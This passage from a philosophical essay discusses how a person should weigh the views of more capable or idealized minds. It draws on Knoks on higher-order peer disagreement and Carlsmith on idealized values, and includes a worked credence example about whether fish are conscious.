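Two minds could also disagree about which of them is more capable. In *Conciliatory views, higher-order disagreements, and defeasible logic*, Knoks discusses Thomas Mulligan's version of this problem, which is about peers. You think Francis is your peer, but another peer says he isn't. Her disagreement gives you a reason to doubt your ability to recognise peers. But you used that ability to recognise her as a peer, so you now have less reason to listen to her. Knoks argues that such cases aren't really paradoxical, using a logic in which one rule can switch off another.

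The problem is also less severe if the woman uses credences, because she can then partly trust both minds. Suppose a second mind tells her that the first is right about consciousness only 60% of the time, and she thinks this figure is as likely to be right as her own estimate of 95%. She should treat the first mind as right 77.5% of the time, the average of the two, and its verdict should leave her with a credence of about 0.72.

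### Which better version of you?

The woman might try to avoid all this by asking what an improved version of herself would think. Some philosophers think that what is valuable for you depends on what you would value if you were better informed, thought more clearly and had fewer biases. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, finds this view attractive but points out that there are many ways to improve a person.

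Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with tiny machines that bounce light around in complicated patterns. He can't explain the appeal, though he says it is a bit like happiness. When Carlsmith asks if it is conscious, galaxy Joe says the closest short answer is no. Carlsmith would rather create a world of happy puppies, and galaxy Joe warns him that this would be a terrible mistake. Galaxy Joe may have discovered something precious, or something may have gone wrong as his brain grew, in which case Carlsmith has no more reason to follow him than to follow an alien.

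Requiring your improved self to have all the relevant information doesn't help much. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods but turns most of its readers into egoists. An altruist who becomes an egoist by reading it will think it opened his eyes, while an altruist who hasn't read it may consider it brainwashing. People who use a machine that produces bliss may likewise come to think that nothing but bliss matters. Before you can consult your improved self, you have to decide whether he has read the novel and used the machine.

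You could ask an improved self to decide, but you would have to choose which one to ask. Carlsmith also sees problems with using your present attitudes to choose, and with looking for a method of improvement that is best whatever your attitudes are. He concludes that your improved selves have authority over your values only if you choose to give it to them.

This applies much less to beliefs about the weather. If one improved version of you expects rain tomorrow and another doesn't, at most one of them is right, and you can wait to see which. You use your present standards to guess which is more reliable, but your choice doesn't make it reliable. In a similar point about clocks, Carlsmith says the best judge of the time is whoever gets it right.

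The woman's question about fish is harder. Suppose one improved version of her spends 1,000 years studying brains and concludes that fish aren't conscious. Another spends 1,000 years learning to observe her own experience and concludes that they are. The woman thinks each is right about such questions 95% of the time and that their mistakes are independent.

| Which version she consults | Her credence that fish are conscious, starting from 0.90 |
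|---|---|
| Only the one who studied brains | 0.32 |
| Only the one who observed her own experience | 0.99 |
| Both | 0.90 |

If there is a fact about whether fish are conscious, one of the two is wrong, so the woman can't just choose an answer, as she might if they disagreed about values. But she also can't look up the answer to see which kind of training worked. If she consults only one of them, her choice of training will largely determine what she believes, so she should consult both, and preferably several others who trained in different ways.

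Carlsmith's point applies most fully to the choice of concepts. If Carnap was right that a new concept can be better or worse for a purpose but not true or false, two far more capable minds could agree on all the facts and still sort them differently. A mind that wanted only to predict how fish behave might drop the concept of consciousness because the concept made no difference to its predictions. The woman could accept all those predictions and still have reason to keep the concept if it helped her decide how people should treat fish.
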